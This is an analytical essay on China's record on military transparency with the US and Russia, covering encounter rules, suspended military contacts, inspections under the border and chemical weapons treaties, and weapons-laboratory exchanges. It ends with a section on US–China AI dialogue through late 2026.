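Coast guards are a difficult case for the idea that China prefers rules of conduct to disclosure. Rules for coast guards would reveal nothing about China's forces and would matter a great deal, yet the existing rules don't cover them. When five Chinese vessels harassed the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* in March 2009, only one belonged to the navy, while two were law enforcement ships and two were fishing boats. Zlomek, an American coast guard captain, thinks the rules could easily be extended to coast guards, and wonders whether China sees an advantage in keeping its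 own unpredictable.

### The launch notices China gives Russia

China signed a launch notification agreement with Russia on 13 October 2009, five years before it accepted even voluntary rules of conduct with the United States. The agreement covers ballistic missiles with a range over 2,000 km that either country fires in the general direction of the other, and all space launches. Notice must arrive between 30 days and 24 hours before the launch. For a missile, it gives the category, launch area, date, time and expected impact area. The launching country sends a further notice within 48 hours after the launch.

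As an exception, after the first five years each side need not report up to two missile launches a year. The notices are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether either country sends them. But both governments must find the arrangement useful, because in December 2020 their defence ministers extended it for ten years, as China's State Council (2020) announced.

Here China accepted an obligation to disclose information about nuclear-capable missiles to a former enemy. It had also accepted rules of conduct with Russia in 1994, including a ban on blinding lasers and on entering declared danger areas at sea. So who the partner is seems to matter at least as much as whether an agreement covers conduct or disclosure.

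Trust may explain why China treats the two countries differently, but geography explains some of it too. China fires most of its intercontinental test missiles north or north-east, towards Russia, which is why the Russians pressed for the agreement. Chinese tests do not normally go east, and American tests in the Pacific do not threaten Chinese territory. China did notify Washington of its 2024 test into the Pacific, without any agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union also began with launches towards each other, agreeing in 1971 to give notice of those that would leave national territory. This was a year before they agreed rules for encounters at sea, and they made a broader launch agreement only in 1988.

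### Why China signed the rules

One explanation is that rules of conduct treat both sides alike. In *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done* (2015), Zhou Bo, the PLA writer who criticised Section 1201, approves of the 2014 rules for putting the two militaries on an "equal footing". He compares them to the American–Soviet agreement between "two giants with almost equal strength", a comparison China had earlier rejected as a sign of hostility. Kraska and Pedrozo, who dislike the air rules, agree about the motive, calling the rules a trophy of great-power status.

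The rules apply equally to both sides, which may have made them attractive to Beijing, but in practice China gave up more. Most encounters happen near China, between Chinese interceptors and slower American patrol aircraft, so a rule about safe separation restrains Chinese pilots far more often than American ones.

The rules also reveal very little, which may explain why China accepted them. This explanation fits the annexes, since China accepted briefings it could limit and refused launch notices that would help foreign sensors. It is also consistent with the argument that disclosure favours the stronger side. But it does not explain why China blocked the encounters code in 2012, which would have revealed just as little.

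The rules' non-binding status does not fully explain why China accepted them but not a launch annex. Ding's objection in 2012 suggests that China cared whether commitments were binding, but the annex would also have been voluntary, like everything under the notification memorandum, and China's launch notification agreement with Russia is binding.

China's objections to American patrols explain more of the record, including the long refusal. Zhou says that all the lethally dangerous encounters took place in China's exclusive economic zone, because of American reconnaissance there. He compares the US Navy to an intruder in a courtyard and asks whether the PLA should keep a safe distance from it. If China wants to drive the patrols away, making them safer is a concession. The risk of a collision may discourage some flights, much as doubt about China's forces may discourage an attack. Kurt Campbell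 similarly said in 2014 that Americans wanted to prevent crises while China wanted to limit American operations.

By 2014 China had reasons to make that concession. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that U.S. Pacific Command summarised, both governments had recognised that they could not settle the legal dispute but could not let an accident wreck their relations. The rules left the dispute open, so China could keep objecting to the patrols, and it did so during the negotiations. The Americans replied that the flights would continue. The Chinese navy was also sailing farther from home, where it would meet American ships more often and could benefit from the rules. In 2012 it had operated in the American economic zones around Hawaii and Guam.

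### Whether the two sides follow the rules

The rules for ships seem to have worked better than those for aircraft. Chinese and American crews practised the encounters code several times in its first 18 months, and Alberque and colleagues judge that navies have applied it relatively successfully. But they report that when the United States tried to use the code and the 2014 rules in the South China Sea, China replied that neither applied in waters where it claims sovereignty.

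Glaser counted at least five unsafe air intercepts in 2014 and found that they had become less frequent by September 2015. This decline, which did not last, came before the air rules took effect, so the rules cannot have caused it. In October 2023 the Pentagon said that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the whole of the previous decade. The Pentagon chose its own definition of risky, which was probably wider than Glaser's, but such a steep rise in its own count is strong evidence that signing the rules had not changed Chinese pilots' behaviour for long.

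Beijing argues that the patrols are the provocation. Zhou complains that Americans say China is welcome to do the same off their coast, knowing that it lacks the capability. He adds that American fighters intercepted Russian military planes 55 miles from Alaska in September 2014. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who objects to interception itself. But Americans mainly object to how close Chinese pilots come, and China's objection to the patrols does not justify rolling a fighter over a patrol plane.

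Both militaries still review the rules, as they did at the MMCA meetings in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai that November. The Chinese navy called the Shanghai discussions "candid, practical and constructive", according to Xinhua. That same week, Xi met the American and Russian presidents in Shenzhen and called for mechanisms for crisis communication and prevention, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

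Neither Xinhua nor Global Times reported how many encounters the officers in Shanghai discussed, or whether either side admitted to breaking a rule. Keeping these reviews confidential probably makes it easier for officers to admit mistakes, but it also means that outsiders mostly hear about the rules when one government accuses the other of breaking them. AMTI therefore suggested that silence might be the best sign that the rules are working. However, a government can keep quiet about a dangerous intercept to protect a summit.

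## Suspending contacts as a political signal

The officers who review the rules for encounters can meet only when their governments allow it, and both governments have cancelled military contacts to show anger over other issues. Finkelstein counts six occasions between 1989 and 2010 when one or both sides cut back contacts. Both did so in March 1996, after China fired missiles near Taiwan and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups, though China's defence minister still visited America later that year. In the other five cases, and in two later ones, one side acted alone.

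| Start, and who acted | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1989, Washington | Killing of demonstrators in Beijing | Arms sales and nearly all contacts | Little beyond settling old arms contracts | Over four years; arms sales never resumed |
| May 1999, Beijing | NATO's bombing of the embassy in Belgrade | Contacts in areas that mattered to Washington | Planning for a restart, by November | Until early 2000 |
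| April 2001, Washington | Collision near Hainan | Ship visits to China, social contacts and most exchanges | A few contacts, approved one by one | Until late 2002 |
| October 2008, Beijing | Arms sale to Taiwan | Planned visits and exchanges | Parallel anti-piracy patrols off Somalia, from December | Four months or a year |
| January 2010, Beijing | Arms sale to Taiwan | Senior visits, and talks on strategic security and arms control | Regular defence and maritime talks | About a year for senior visits |
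| September 2011, Beijing | Arms sale to Taiwan | Some exchanges | Yearly defence talks | A few months |
| August 2022, Beijing | Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Calls between commanders, policy talks and maritime safety talks | Occasional meetings of ministers | 15 months, until the summit of November 2023 |

Washington imposed the two longest breaks. In April 2001 a Pentagon memo proposed suspending all contacts with the PLA, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld settled for approving them case by case only after the White House objected. *US–China military relations* (Saunders and Bowie, 2016) reports that Chinese attachés could not enter the Pentagon for several years. It records 25 exchanges in 2000 and five in 2001, and the yearly total did not pass 20 again until 2006.

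The two sides don't always agree on when a break ended. American officials dated the recovery from the 2008 break to policy talks in Beijing in February 2009, but the Chinese dated it to General Xu Caihou's visit to the United States that October. By the Chinese dating, normal relations lasted about three months before the next arms sale.

### The obstacles

Beijing justifies suspensions by putting political agreement before military ties, as Chen Zhou put it before transparency. On this view, a government that arms Taiwan has already damaged military ties, and cancelling a visit only acknowledges the damage. Chinese officials therefore blame the breaks on "obstacles" that only the United States can remove. Kan lists four: arms sales to Taiwan, reconnaissance by American ships and aircraft near China, the legal limits in section 1201, and the Pentagon's annual report on China's military.

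By 2019 the Chinese were also complaining that American policy documents treated China as an adversary, and saying this made it harder for China to be more transparent. In *US China Military to Military Relations*, Erickson (2019) calls the preconditions "nonstarters" in Washington and says Beijing did not seem open to substantial concessions.

An American defence secretary could not meet most of these demands. Congress wrote the legal limits and requires the report, and the arms sales follow from the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979. The executive branch could end the reconnaissance patrols without Congress, but it considers them lawful.

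China has not treated the list as a set of real conditions either. It restored contacts in 2009, 2011 and 2023 with all four obstacles still in place. So the list explains why contacts stopped much better than why they resumed.

### Why both sides use this tool

Neither military loses much by cancelling a visit, as Finkelstein points out, because the two have had no important joint project since the 1980s. Suspending contacts also keeps a dispute contained, since trade and diplomacy can continue in the meantime. Some analysts think this makes military contact a useful outlet for political tension. Others object that militaries that repeatedly suspend and resume contact will find it hard to work together when they need to.

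Saunders and Bowie write that Chinese leaders also saw suspending contacts as leverage, because they thought the United States valued the contacts more than China did. After the 2008 financial crisis, some retired PLA officers wanted to go further and punish American companies that sold arms to Taiwan. Beijing threatened sanctions but did not impose them, and suspended military contacts instead.

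Serving officers were less happy with this. Saunders, who met many of them between 2011 and 2014, found them resentful that the PLA had to give up useful contacts whenever China wanted to protest about Taiwan. The contacts had become more valuable by then because the PLA was operating farther from home, in places such as the Gulf of Aden and Libya, and wanted to learn from American experience. Its better weapons and training also made it less likely to embarrass itself in front of foreigners.

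### The American case for constant contact

American officials usually argue that contact is most valuable when relations are worst. Defense Secretary Robert Gates told a conference in Singapore in June 2010 that he wanted sustained and reliable contacts to reduce miscommunication and miscalculation. Michael Schiffer, a Pentagon official, said in January 2011 that military contact should not be treated as a "reward or favor" to the United States or used to punish it.

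That is a sensible principle, but Washington has not followed it consistently. Rumsfeld said in May 2001 that he had ruled out ship visits because "it really wasn't business as usual", and a Chinese spokesman might say something similar after an arms sale. The Pentagon also punished China by withdrawing its invitation to RIMPAC in 2018. The Americans have a better case on safety. Wuthnow, in *Future of China US Military Relations*, an online discussion about contacts in 2019, says that the most important result for the United States is the safety of its personnel in unplanned encounters with Chinese forces. Cancelling talks about near-collisions might put pilots in danger, unlike cancelling a ship visit.

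The principle also assumes that the danger comes from misunderstanding. Kan describes a rival view, that the two militaries understand each other fairly well but want incompatible things. For example, the United States wants to patrol near China, and China wants those patrols to stop. More meetings would not settle that. American officials who keep telling Beijing how much the contacts matter also show it how much a suspension would hurt. Kan mentions that the US military could instead make fewer eager requests and concentrate on the safety of its people.

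### Campbell and Weitz

Wortzel reports that Kurt Campbell, then a Pentagon official, flew to Beijing in November 1999, six months after the embassy bombing, to meet PLA leaders and discuss future contacts. Campbell later drew lessons from that period with Richard Weitz in *The Limits of U.S.-China Military Cooperation* (2005). According to Kan, they concluded that security ties can follow the wider relationship but not lead it. They advised modest expectations and warned that the PLA would suspend exchanges to send messages or to retaliate.

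The record since then mostly supports them. Contacts grew quickly after 2012, when Beijing began calling for a "new type of great power relations" with Washington. Saunders and Bowie count 17 exchanges that year and 39 in 2014. Political leaders initiated this increase, and the military followed. A senior PLA officer told Saunders privately that Xi Jinping had ordered the military to meet the Americans more often. Xi also commissioned two outside studies of military ties, apparently because he was dissatisfied with the options the PLA had given him.

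Good political relations do not guarantee good military ones. Relations were good overall in the first decade of the century, when China joined the World Trade Organization and the two governments opened new high-level dialogues, yet military contacts broke down repeatedly. These contacts seem to depend less on the general state of relations than on Taiwan and on accidents.

Military events can also worsen the wider relationship, though military leaders probably cannot create a friendship between the two countries. In 2001, a single accidental collision between two aircraft damaged relations between the governments for months. Kan sees a more general risk that mistrust between the militaries could drive the whole relationship.

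### Which contacts survive

Both governments have usually kept some contacts going, but not always the same ones. Saunders and Bowie count no high-level visits in 2010, but four rounds of regular talks and three exchanges between specialists. Officers met in Honolulu that October to discuss safety at sea, and the yearly defence talks went ahead. This pattern is what one would expect if a suspension is mainly a signal, because declining to host the American defence secretary, as China did that June, attracts far more attention than a meeting of naval captains. The PLA also benefited from the talks, where it complained about American reconnaissance.

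China has sometimes matched its retaliation to the offence. In 2014, after the United States indicted five PLA officers on charges of stealing intellectual property through computer networks, China suspended a dialogue on cyber security but kept other contacts going. When the United States announced the sale of two warships and anti-tank missiles to Taiwan in December 2015, China did not order a major suspension of contacts. It seemed to be moving away from its old habit of suspending contacts broadly.

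In August 2022 China did roughly the opposite of what it had done in 2010, stopping working-level talks while keeping an occasional meeting at the top. Beijing cancelled talks between theatre commanders, defence policy talks and the MMCA meetings, the contacts most useful for preventing an accident. The two defence ministers still met in Cambodia that November.

A likely reason is the size of the grievance. Arms sales to Taiwan were almost routine, but Pelosi was the highest-ranking American official to visit the island in 25 years. The embassy bombing, which killed three Chinese citizens, had also led China to stop contacts in areas of particular concern to Washington. Two cases are not many, though, and there may be another reason. Campbell wrote in 2014 that, by Chinese logic, the less "operational intimacy" the Americans have with the PLA, the better the PLA deters them. China may gain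 most from leaving American commanders in doubt when tension over Taiwan is high, which is when the Americans most want to talk.

A signed agreement does not guarantee that a channel will stay open. China cancelled the MMCA meetings even though attending them is the one firm duty in the agreements between the two militaries. The two sides had also failed to hold the full annual meeting in 2011.

Military contacts recovered slowly after the November 2023 summit. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin did not speak to his new Chinese counterpart, Dong Jun, until April 2024 (Robertson, 2024, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*). In November 2024 Dong declined to meet Austin, the first breakdown in a year according to Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*. Officers from the two sides still held their annual maritime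 safety conference that month, as Global Times reported, so China had returned to cancelling visible meetings while keeping technical ones.

### Telephones that nobody answers

A crisis telephone link should be the last contact to be suspended, since it exists for times of tension. The two presidents have had a hotline since 1998 and the defence ministries since 2008, and the ministries agreed on procedures for a secure video link in 2015. American commanders also hoped to get to know their counterparts personally. General Richard Myers, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in Beijing in 2004 that it was "always an advantage" to be able to telephone somebody you know fairly well. Admiral Mike Mullen, who later held the same post, was still hoping for such a relationship in 2011.

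Personal relationships between American and Chinese officers seem to help very little. James Nolan interviewed 11 retired American generals and admirals who had dealt with the PLA and concluded, according to Saunders and Bowie, that such relationships have minimal operational value. A Chinese officer who likes his American counterpart still lacks the authority to settle a crisis with him.

In April 2001 Chinese officials did not return the American ambassador's calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Beijing declined Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's request for a call on the secure line. The technology had improved a great deal in 22 years, but a call still needed permission from top Party leaders. They may want time to agree on a position before anyone speaks for China. They may also think that a reassuring call would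 make the next American flight or arms sale easier.

### Contacts in late 2026

The two militaries are talking regularly again, and their talks are again serving a political agreement. Their crisis communication working group held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. They discussed additional channels for managing a crisis and ways to communicate quickly, according to the American summary carried by Newsroom America. The Chinese defence ministry's spokesperson, Chen Xi, said that China valued "strategic communication" with the US military and hoped both sides would carry out what their presidents had agreed, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026).

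More senior visits may follow. On 6 November Stephen Orlins, president of the National Committee on US–China Relations, told a forum in Hainan by video that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Pacific Command, might soon go to China. Paparo's visit would be the first by a head of that command since 2015, according to *媒体：美防长与印太司令或很快访华* (2026), the Russian state agency Sputnik's summary of a Hong Kong newspaper report. By early December neither government had announced a date.

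The political conditions are favourable. Zhou (2026), in *Does Pete Hegseth’s volte-face on China reflect an America in decline?*, discusses Hegseth's speech at the Singapore defence conference this year, which contained fewer attacks on China than before and did not mention Taiwan. When Xi and President Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to draw up an action plan for what Beijing calls a "constructive relationship of strategic stability".

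China still uses military meetings to show displeasure, though for now it is doing so with countries other than the United States. It sent only a defence attaché to this year's meeting of Asia-Pacific defence ministers in the Philippines. Asked why, a spokesperson complained about the Philippines' conduct, according to China Military's *Regular Press Conference of the Ministry of National Defense* (2026). A big US arms sale to Taiwan could lead China to treat the United States this way again. Neither government's summary of the November talks mentions a promise to keep answering calls if that happens.

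## Cases in which China has admitted foreign inspectors

China can cancel most of its military contacts with the United States whenever it likes, but it has also accepted inspections that it has no right to refuse. Russian officers check Chinese army units near the border, and international inspectors have visited Chinese chemical plants hundreds of times. In the 1990s, China's nuclear weapons designers also received American colleagues without a treaty. China therefore does not always refuse access, but it is not obvious why it agreed in these cases and refused in others.

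### Counting troops on the old Soviet border

In November 1989 China and the Soviet Union began talks on cutting forces along their border. The Soviet Union broke up before the talks finished. Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, acting as one side, resumed them with China in 1992, according to FAS's *Mutual Reduction of Military Forces in the Border Areas*. The five countries signed one agreement in Shanghai in April 1996 and a second in Moscow a year later.

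Both agreements cover a zone extending 100 km into each side's territory. The five governments sent the first agreement to the United Nations (Qin, Arystanbekova and colleagues (1996), in *Letter dated 13 May 1996 from the representatives of China, Kazakstan, Kyrgyzstan*). Under it, each side reports every year how many troops and major weapons it has in the zone, and neither may share the figures with anyone else. Exercises in the zone may involve at most 40,000 troops on the eastern part of the Russian–Chinese border, and at most 4,000 troops or 50 tanks elsewhere.

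The 1996 agreement gives neither side a right to inspect. If one side suspects a violation, the other must answer its questions within seven days, or two in an emergency. The suspected side may then, "at its own discretion", invite the other to come and look. A side must invite observers unconditionally only to exercises of 35,000 troops or more, and so only to exercises in the east that come close to the size limit. For smaller exercises of at least 25,000 troops, the duty depends on reciprocity. The guests may send six observers, and the host decides where they go.

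The second agreement went much further. It limits each side to 130,400 troops, excluding border guards, and 3,900 tanks in the zone, according to the text in zakonpravo.kz's *The ratification of the agreement between the Republic of Kazakhstan*. It also caps artillery, combat aircraft and short-range missile launchers. The four former Soviet states share one quota, and Russia planned to cut its forces in the zone by 15%.

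The inspections appear to work as follows. Each side sends the other its data on the units in the zone. The inspecting side picks a unit, gives notice and sends a team through an agreed entry point. The host must let the team in and may delay the visit only because of events beyond its control. After the initial cuts, each side can apparently inspect the other twice a year on the eastern section of the border and twice on the western, which makes eight inspections a year between the two sides.

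The two sides seem to have used most of this allowance. They carried out more than 140 inspections in two decades, or about seven a year, according to Xinhua's *China completes border disarmament inspections with four countries* (2017), which summarises a report in the PLA's newspaper. If half of these took place in China, foreign officers have inspected PLA border units about 70 times. The newspaper also reported that forces and weapons were below the agreed limits, but outsiders can't check this because the data are secret.

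The inspections were still taking place in June 2026, when a PLA team spent two days with units in Russia's Eastern Military District, including an air defence missile unit, according to Shi in *Chinese military team inspects Russian bases as Putin hails 'natural allies'*. The 1997 agreement was due to expire at the end of 2020 but renews automatically every five years unless one side objects, so it has presumably renewed twice.

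The equal ceilings were harder on Russia than on China. Khabarovsk, Vladivostok and long stretches of the Trans-Siberian Railway lie close to the border, while Harbin, the nearest big Chinese city, is hundreds of kilometres away, so the PLA could more easily keep troops outside the zone. The areas around Khabarovsk and Vladivostok are apparently exempt from the ceilings and from inspection, which gives Russia some relief. Even so, China let the army of a former enemy count its soldiers and tanks. The PLA offers the United States no comparable openness about its capabilities.

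### Chemical inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, bans chemical weapons. Its 193 members must declare any weapons they have and any factories that work with certain chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check these declarations.

China declares many factories because it has the world's largest chemical industry. In 2015 it listed 38 facilities for "Schedule 2" chemicals, which could be turned into weapons but have some commercial uses. It also listed 176 for "Schedule 3" chemicals, such as phosgene, which industry uses in large amounts, and 1,211 for other organic chemicals. In 2016 inspectors visited eight Schedule 2 facilities, seven Schedule 3 facilities and 13 of the other organic chemical plants. At that rate, a Schedule 2 facility would be inspected about every five years, and one of the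 other organic chemical plants about once in 90 years.

By the end of 2024 China had received 701 inspections from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, which China's State Council Information Office says is more than any other country. By March 2026 the industrial total had passed 540, with no unresolved issues (Shen (2026), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation*). These totals come from the Chinese government, but its diplomats present them to the OPCW, which could easily catch a false figure. For scale, the OPCW carried out 200 industrial inspections worldwide in 2024 (OPCW (2025)).

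Most of the other inspections concern chemical weapons that Japanese troops abandoned in China in 1945. The OPCW made 13 of these inspections in 2024. Japan has to pay for destroying the weapons, and China complains that Japan has missed four deadlines. By the end of 2024, about 77% of the roughly 154,000 items that China had declared had been destroyed. In this case China wants more inspection, and Shen called for stronger OPCW monitoring of Japan's work.

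The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host protect secrets through "managed access". The detailed rules apply to challenge inspections, in which one member accuses another and inspectors can visit a site the accused state never declared. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to testing for the presence of listed chemicals, so that inspectors do not learn the recipe for a commercial product. It can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If the host keeps something hidden, it has to make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is unrelated to chemical weapons.

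Nobody knows whether China would accept a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because no state has ever requested one. The US State Department has said in recent years that it cannot certify China's compliance, citing Chinese research on toxins and on drugs that could be used as weapons. The United States could have requested a challenge inspection but did not. The law Congress passed in 1998 to implement the convention also allows the president to refuse any inspection of the United States that might threaten national security, an exception that is not in the treaty.

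China's record is therefore very good on routine visits to declared plants, where it has the least to hide. Still, at a review conference, China (2023) asked for fewer repeat visits to plants that handle certain flame-retardant chemicals and for less "arbitrary discretion" in judging the results. It also argued for a more even spread of inspections between countries, which would help China because it receives the most. These requests don't amount to obstruction, and during the pandemic China opened five temporary entry points for inspectors and let them in during public holidays.

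China objects more firmly to new powers for inspectors. Shen objected to the OPCW team that identifies who has used chemical weapons, arguing that the convention gives the team no such mandate. China seems much more willing to accept inspectors who check declarations than investigators who assign blame.

### The weapons laboratories

American and Chinese nuclear weapons designers met regularly in the 1990s. Danny Stillman, who had run the intelligence division at Los Alamos National Laboratory, visited China repeatedly from 1990. His hosts showed him weapons institutes and the nuclear test base in the north-western desert. The PLA showed visiting American generals much less. The Chinese scientists may have wanted to deter the United States, the stronger power, by showing that their weapons worked.

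By the middle of the decade these contacts had become an official programme. Three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, worked with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads, and with civilian institutes. Scientists from each country visited the other and discussed test ban verification, export controls and preventing the theft of nuclear material, but not weapon design.

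The high point was a joint demonstration in July 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a research centre outside central Beijing. The two sides set up a model system for guarding nuclear material, with controlled entry, alarms and instruments to track the amount of material. The Americans had done similar work at real storage sites in Russia, but in Beijing they did not inspect any Chinese stockpile. Chinese specialists saw modern equipment that they could copy or buy, and the Americans gained some hope that China would use it to protect its actual stockpiles.

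The programme ended within a year. The committee under Representative Christopher Cox published its report on 25 May 1999, alleging that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads. It described scientific exchanges as one way China collected secrets. American intelligence agencies had concluded a month earlier that China had obtained classified information by spying and that this had probably helped its weapons programme. But they could not separate the effect of spying from that of published material, contacts with foreign scientists and China's own work. A review published by Stanford University in December 1999 criticised the Cox Report for factual errors and poorly supported charges.

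The exchanges had become a source of deep distrust. In 1994 Hu Side, the head of the Chinese academy, had visited Los Alamos and hugged a Taiwanese-born scientist there, Wen Ho Lee, and the hug later became one of the reasons for suspecting Lee. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling secret data, though never with spying for China, and in 2000 they dropped all but one in exchange for a guilty plea.

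Beijing denied the charges of theft. In July 1999 it announced that it had long ago mastered neutron bomb technology itself, and so tried to show that it had not needed to steal a design. China thus disclosed a nuclear capability in response to an accusation, which it had rarely done in response to years of American requests for transparency.

The United States closed the programme because it feared what guests might learn. In the act that contains section 1201, Congress also temporarily barred visitors from "sensitive" countries, including China, from the national laboratories, though the energy secretary could grant exceptions. The exchanges would probably have paused anyway, because China had already suspended many contacts over the Belgrade bombing. Cooperation on nuclear security later resumed, mainly with China's civilian nuclear bodies, which hosted another demonstration in Beijing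 in 2005.

### Five features compared

| Feature | Border agreements | Chemical inspections | Laboratory exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal obligations | Equal ceilings and inspection rights | The same rules for every member | Visits both ways, with no fixed duties |
| Form | Five states acting as two sides | Multilateral, with an international inspectorate | Bilateral |
| Sensitivity of the site | Moderate: army units near a border | Mostly low: commercial factories | Low at the Beijing demonstration, high at the test base |
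| Partner's strength | Stronger when talks began, weaker later | Not a military rival, though rivals are members | Much stronger |
| China's gain | Fewer Russian troops and a quieter border | Japan's duty to clean up, and normal chemical trade | Technical knowledge and professional recognition |

The partner's strength explains least about when China opens up. China began the border talks with the Soviet Union and showed its test base to an American intelligence specialist, which it would not have done if it opened up only to weaker states. These cases count against the argument that transparency serves the stronger side, at least as a description of what China does.

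Inspection may be easier for China to accept when it is multilateral, because no single rival gets the credit or the raw data. But China signed a bilateral launch notification agreement with Russia, and a multilateral form does not guarantee access. In July 2021 China rejected a World Health Organization plan for further work on the origins of Covid-19, which included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. The WHO is as multilateral as the OPCW and no stronger than China. The difference was that the WHO plan singled out China and implied suspicion, whereas a routine chemical inspection could happen in any member state.

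Equal obligations distinguish the three cases from American requests somewhat better. Two of the three have such obligations in writing, while many of the requests, such as the one to fly in a Su-27, did not. But equal obligations can't be sufficient, because China would not agree with the United States to give advance notice of missile launches, an arrangement that would have bound both countries equally.

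The sensitivity of the sites explains China's choices about as well. The PLA has never let Americans into its national command centre, and most of the places it has opened to inspectors are much less important. Stillman's trips are the exception, but he came as a guest, and his hosts chose what to show him. China has not given any foreigner a right to inspect its nuclear weapons, but no one has asked it to on terms that the United States has accepted for itself. American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases only under treaties that limited both arsenals.

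What China gained best distinguishes the cases. In the border agreements, China gave up information in return for a limit on the forces facing it, the kind of deal that Coe and Vaynman modelled. The Chemical Weapons Convention gave China a legal claim on Japan, and staying outside it would have cut China off from trade in some chemicals. American visitors to the PLA usually offered a return visit, which Chinese officers may have liked but did not need.

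This explanation can easily be made to fit any decision, because one can find some gain in whatever a government agreed to and decide that the gain was too small in whatever it refused. It is informative only if one can identify the gain before knowing what the government decided. That is possible for the border agreements, because the negotiations were meant to set the ceilings, but much harder for the laboratory exchanges, because nobody outside China knows how useful its scientists found the visits.

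In all these cases, the limits of the inspection were also clear before anyone arrived. A Russian inspector may count tanks within 100 km of the border, and a chemical inspector may check a declared plant. An American general who asks to see "real training" sets no such limit, so his hosts can't know what he will ask for next time.

Three cases are too few to settle this, because five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways and several rules would fit the record equally well. One of the three was also not an inspection. There are a few other examples, such as the stations China hosts to monitor the nuclear test ban, but including them would not change the numbers much.

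Compared with the United States, China does not seem unusually hostile to inspection as such. China's State Council Information Office supports a binding protocol to verify the ban on biological weapons. The United States rejected a draft protocol in 2001, partly to protect its companies' secrets and its biodefence work. China has risked little by supporting a protocol that Washington opposes, so its support is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept if inspectors were actually coming.

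China had accepted the border inspections and the chemical inspections by 1997, when it was far weaker than it is today, and has accepted no new inspections of its armed forces on that scale since. This timing may be the fact hardest to reconcile with the expectation that a stronger China will be more open.

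## Proposals for AI evaluators and laboratory visits between China and the United States

Neither China nor the United States has publicly asked the other to admit inspectors to its AI companies. The closest thing to an official proposal came on 10 November 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They could do that without giving each other access to their models.

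### Official talks since 2024

The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Xi and President Biden had agreed to them the previous November. Each side explained how it handled AI risks. The Americans also complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. They issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was president. In November 2024 he and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither offered the other a way to check compliance.

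Talks resumed under President Trump. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should discuss AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent then discussed AI during trade talks in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers their discussion in one sentence. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism.

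This was a change from the Geneva talks, which diplomats had led. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the trade teams meet fairly often and have a stable channel, and they would probably steer the AI talks towards trade questions such as export controls. That could also turn safety measures into bargaining chips. A trade negotiator might hold back a laboratory visit to get a concession on semiconductors, much as both governments have held back military visits over Taiwan.

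After the Washington summit a few days later, the two governments published almost identical paragraphs about the new AI dialogue and the channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The dialogue is to "exchange views on risks and benefits". Neither paragraph mentions visits, testing or inspection.

The main difference is in the name. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it also said that the two sides had agreed to use that term. But China's foreign ministry called the technology AI in its list of results. The Americans promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese promised it "in November 2026".

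The incident channel is the most practical result so far, but Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. Bessent has mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups as subjects for future talks, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Even with an agreed list of incidents, each government would decide what to report, and the company involved would first have to tell its own government.

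### What happened in November

Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November would advance the dialogue. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the two countries should coordinate more against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further, reporting an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails". Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The guardrails do not appear in Xinhua's account, and in September Trump had said he was reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On the day of the meeting, he told Asia-Pacific leaders he opposed global AI rules, according to EconoTimes'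 *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). If the two leaders did agree on guardrails, they have not explained what these are.

If officials held a separate AI dialogue in November, neither government seems to have published the session's results by early December. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami that month (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

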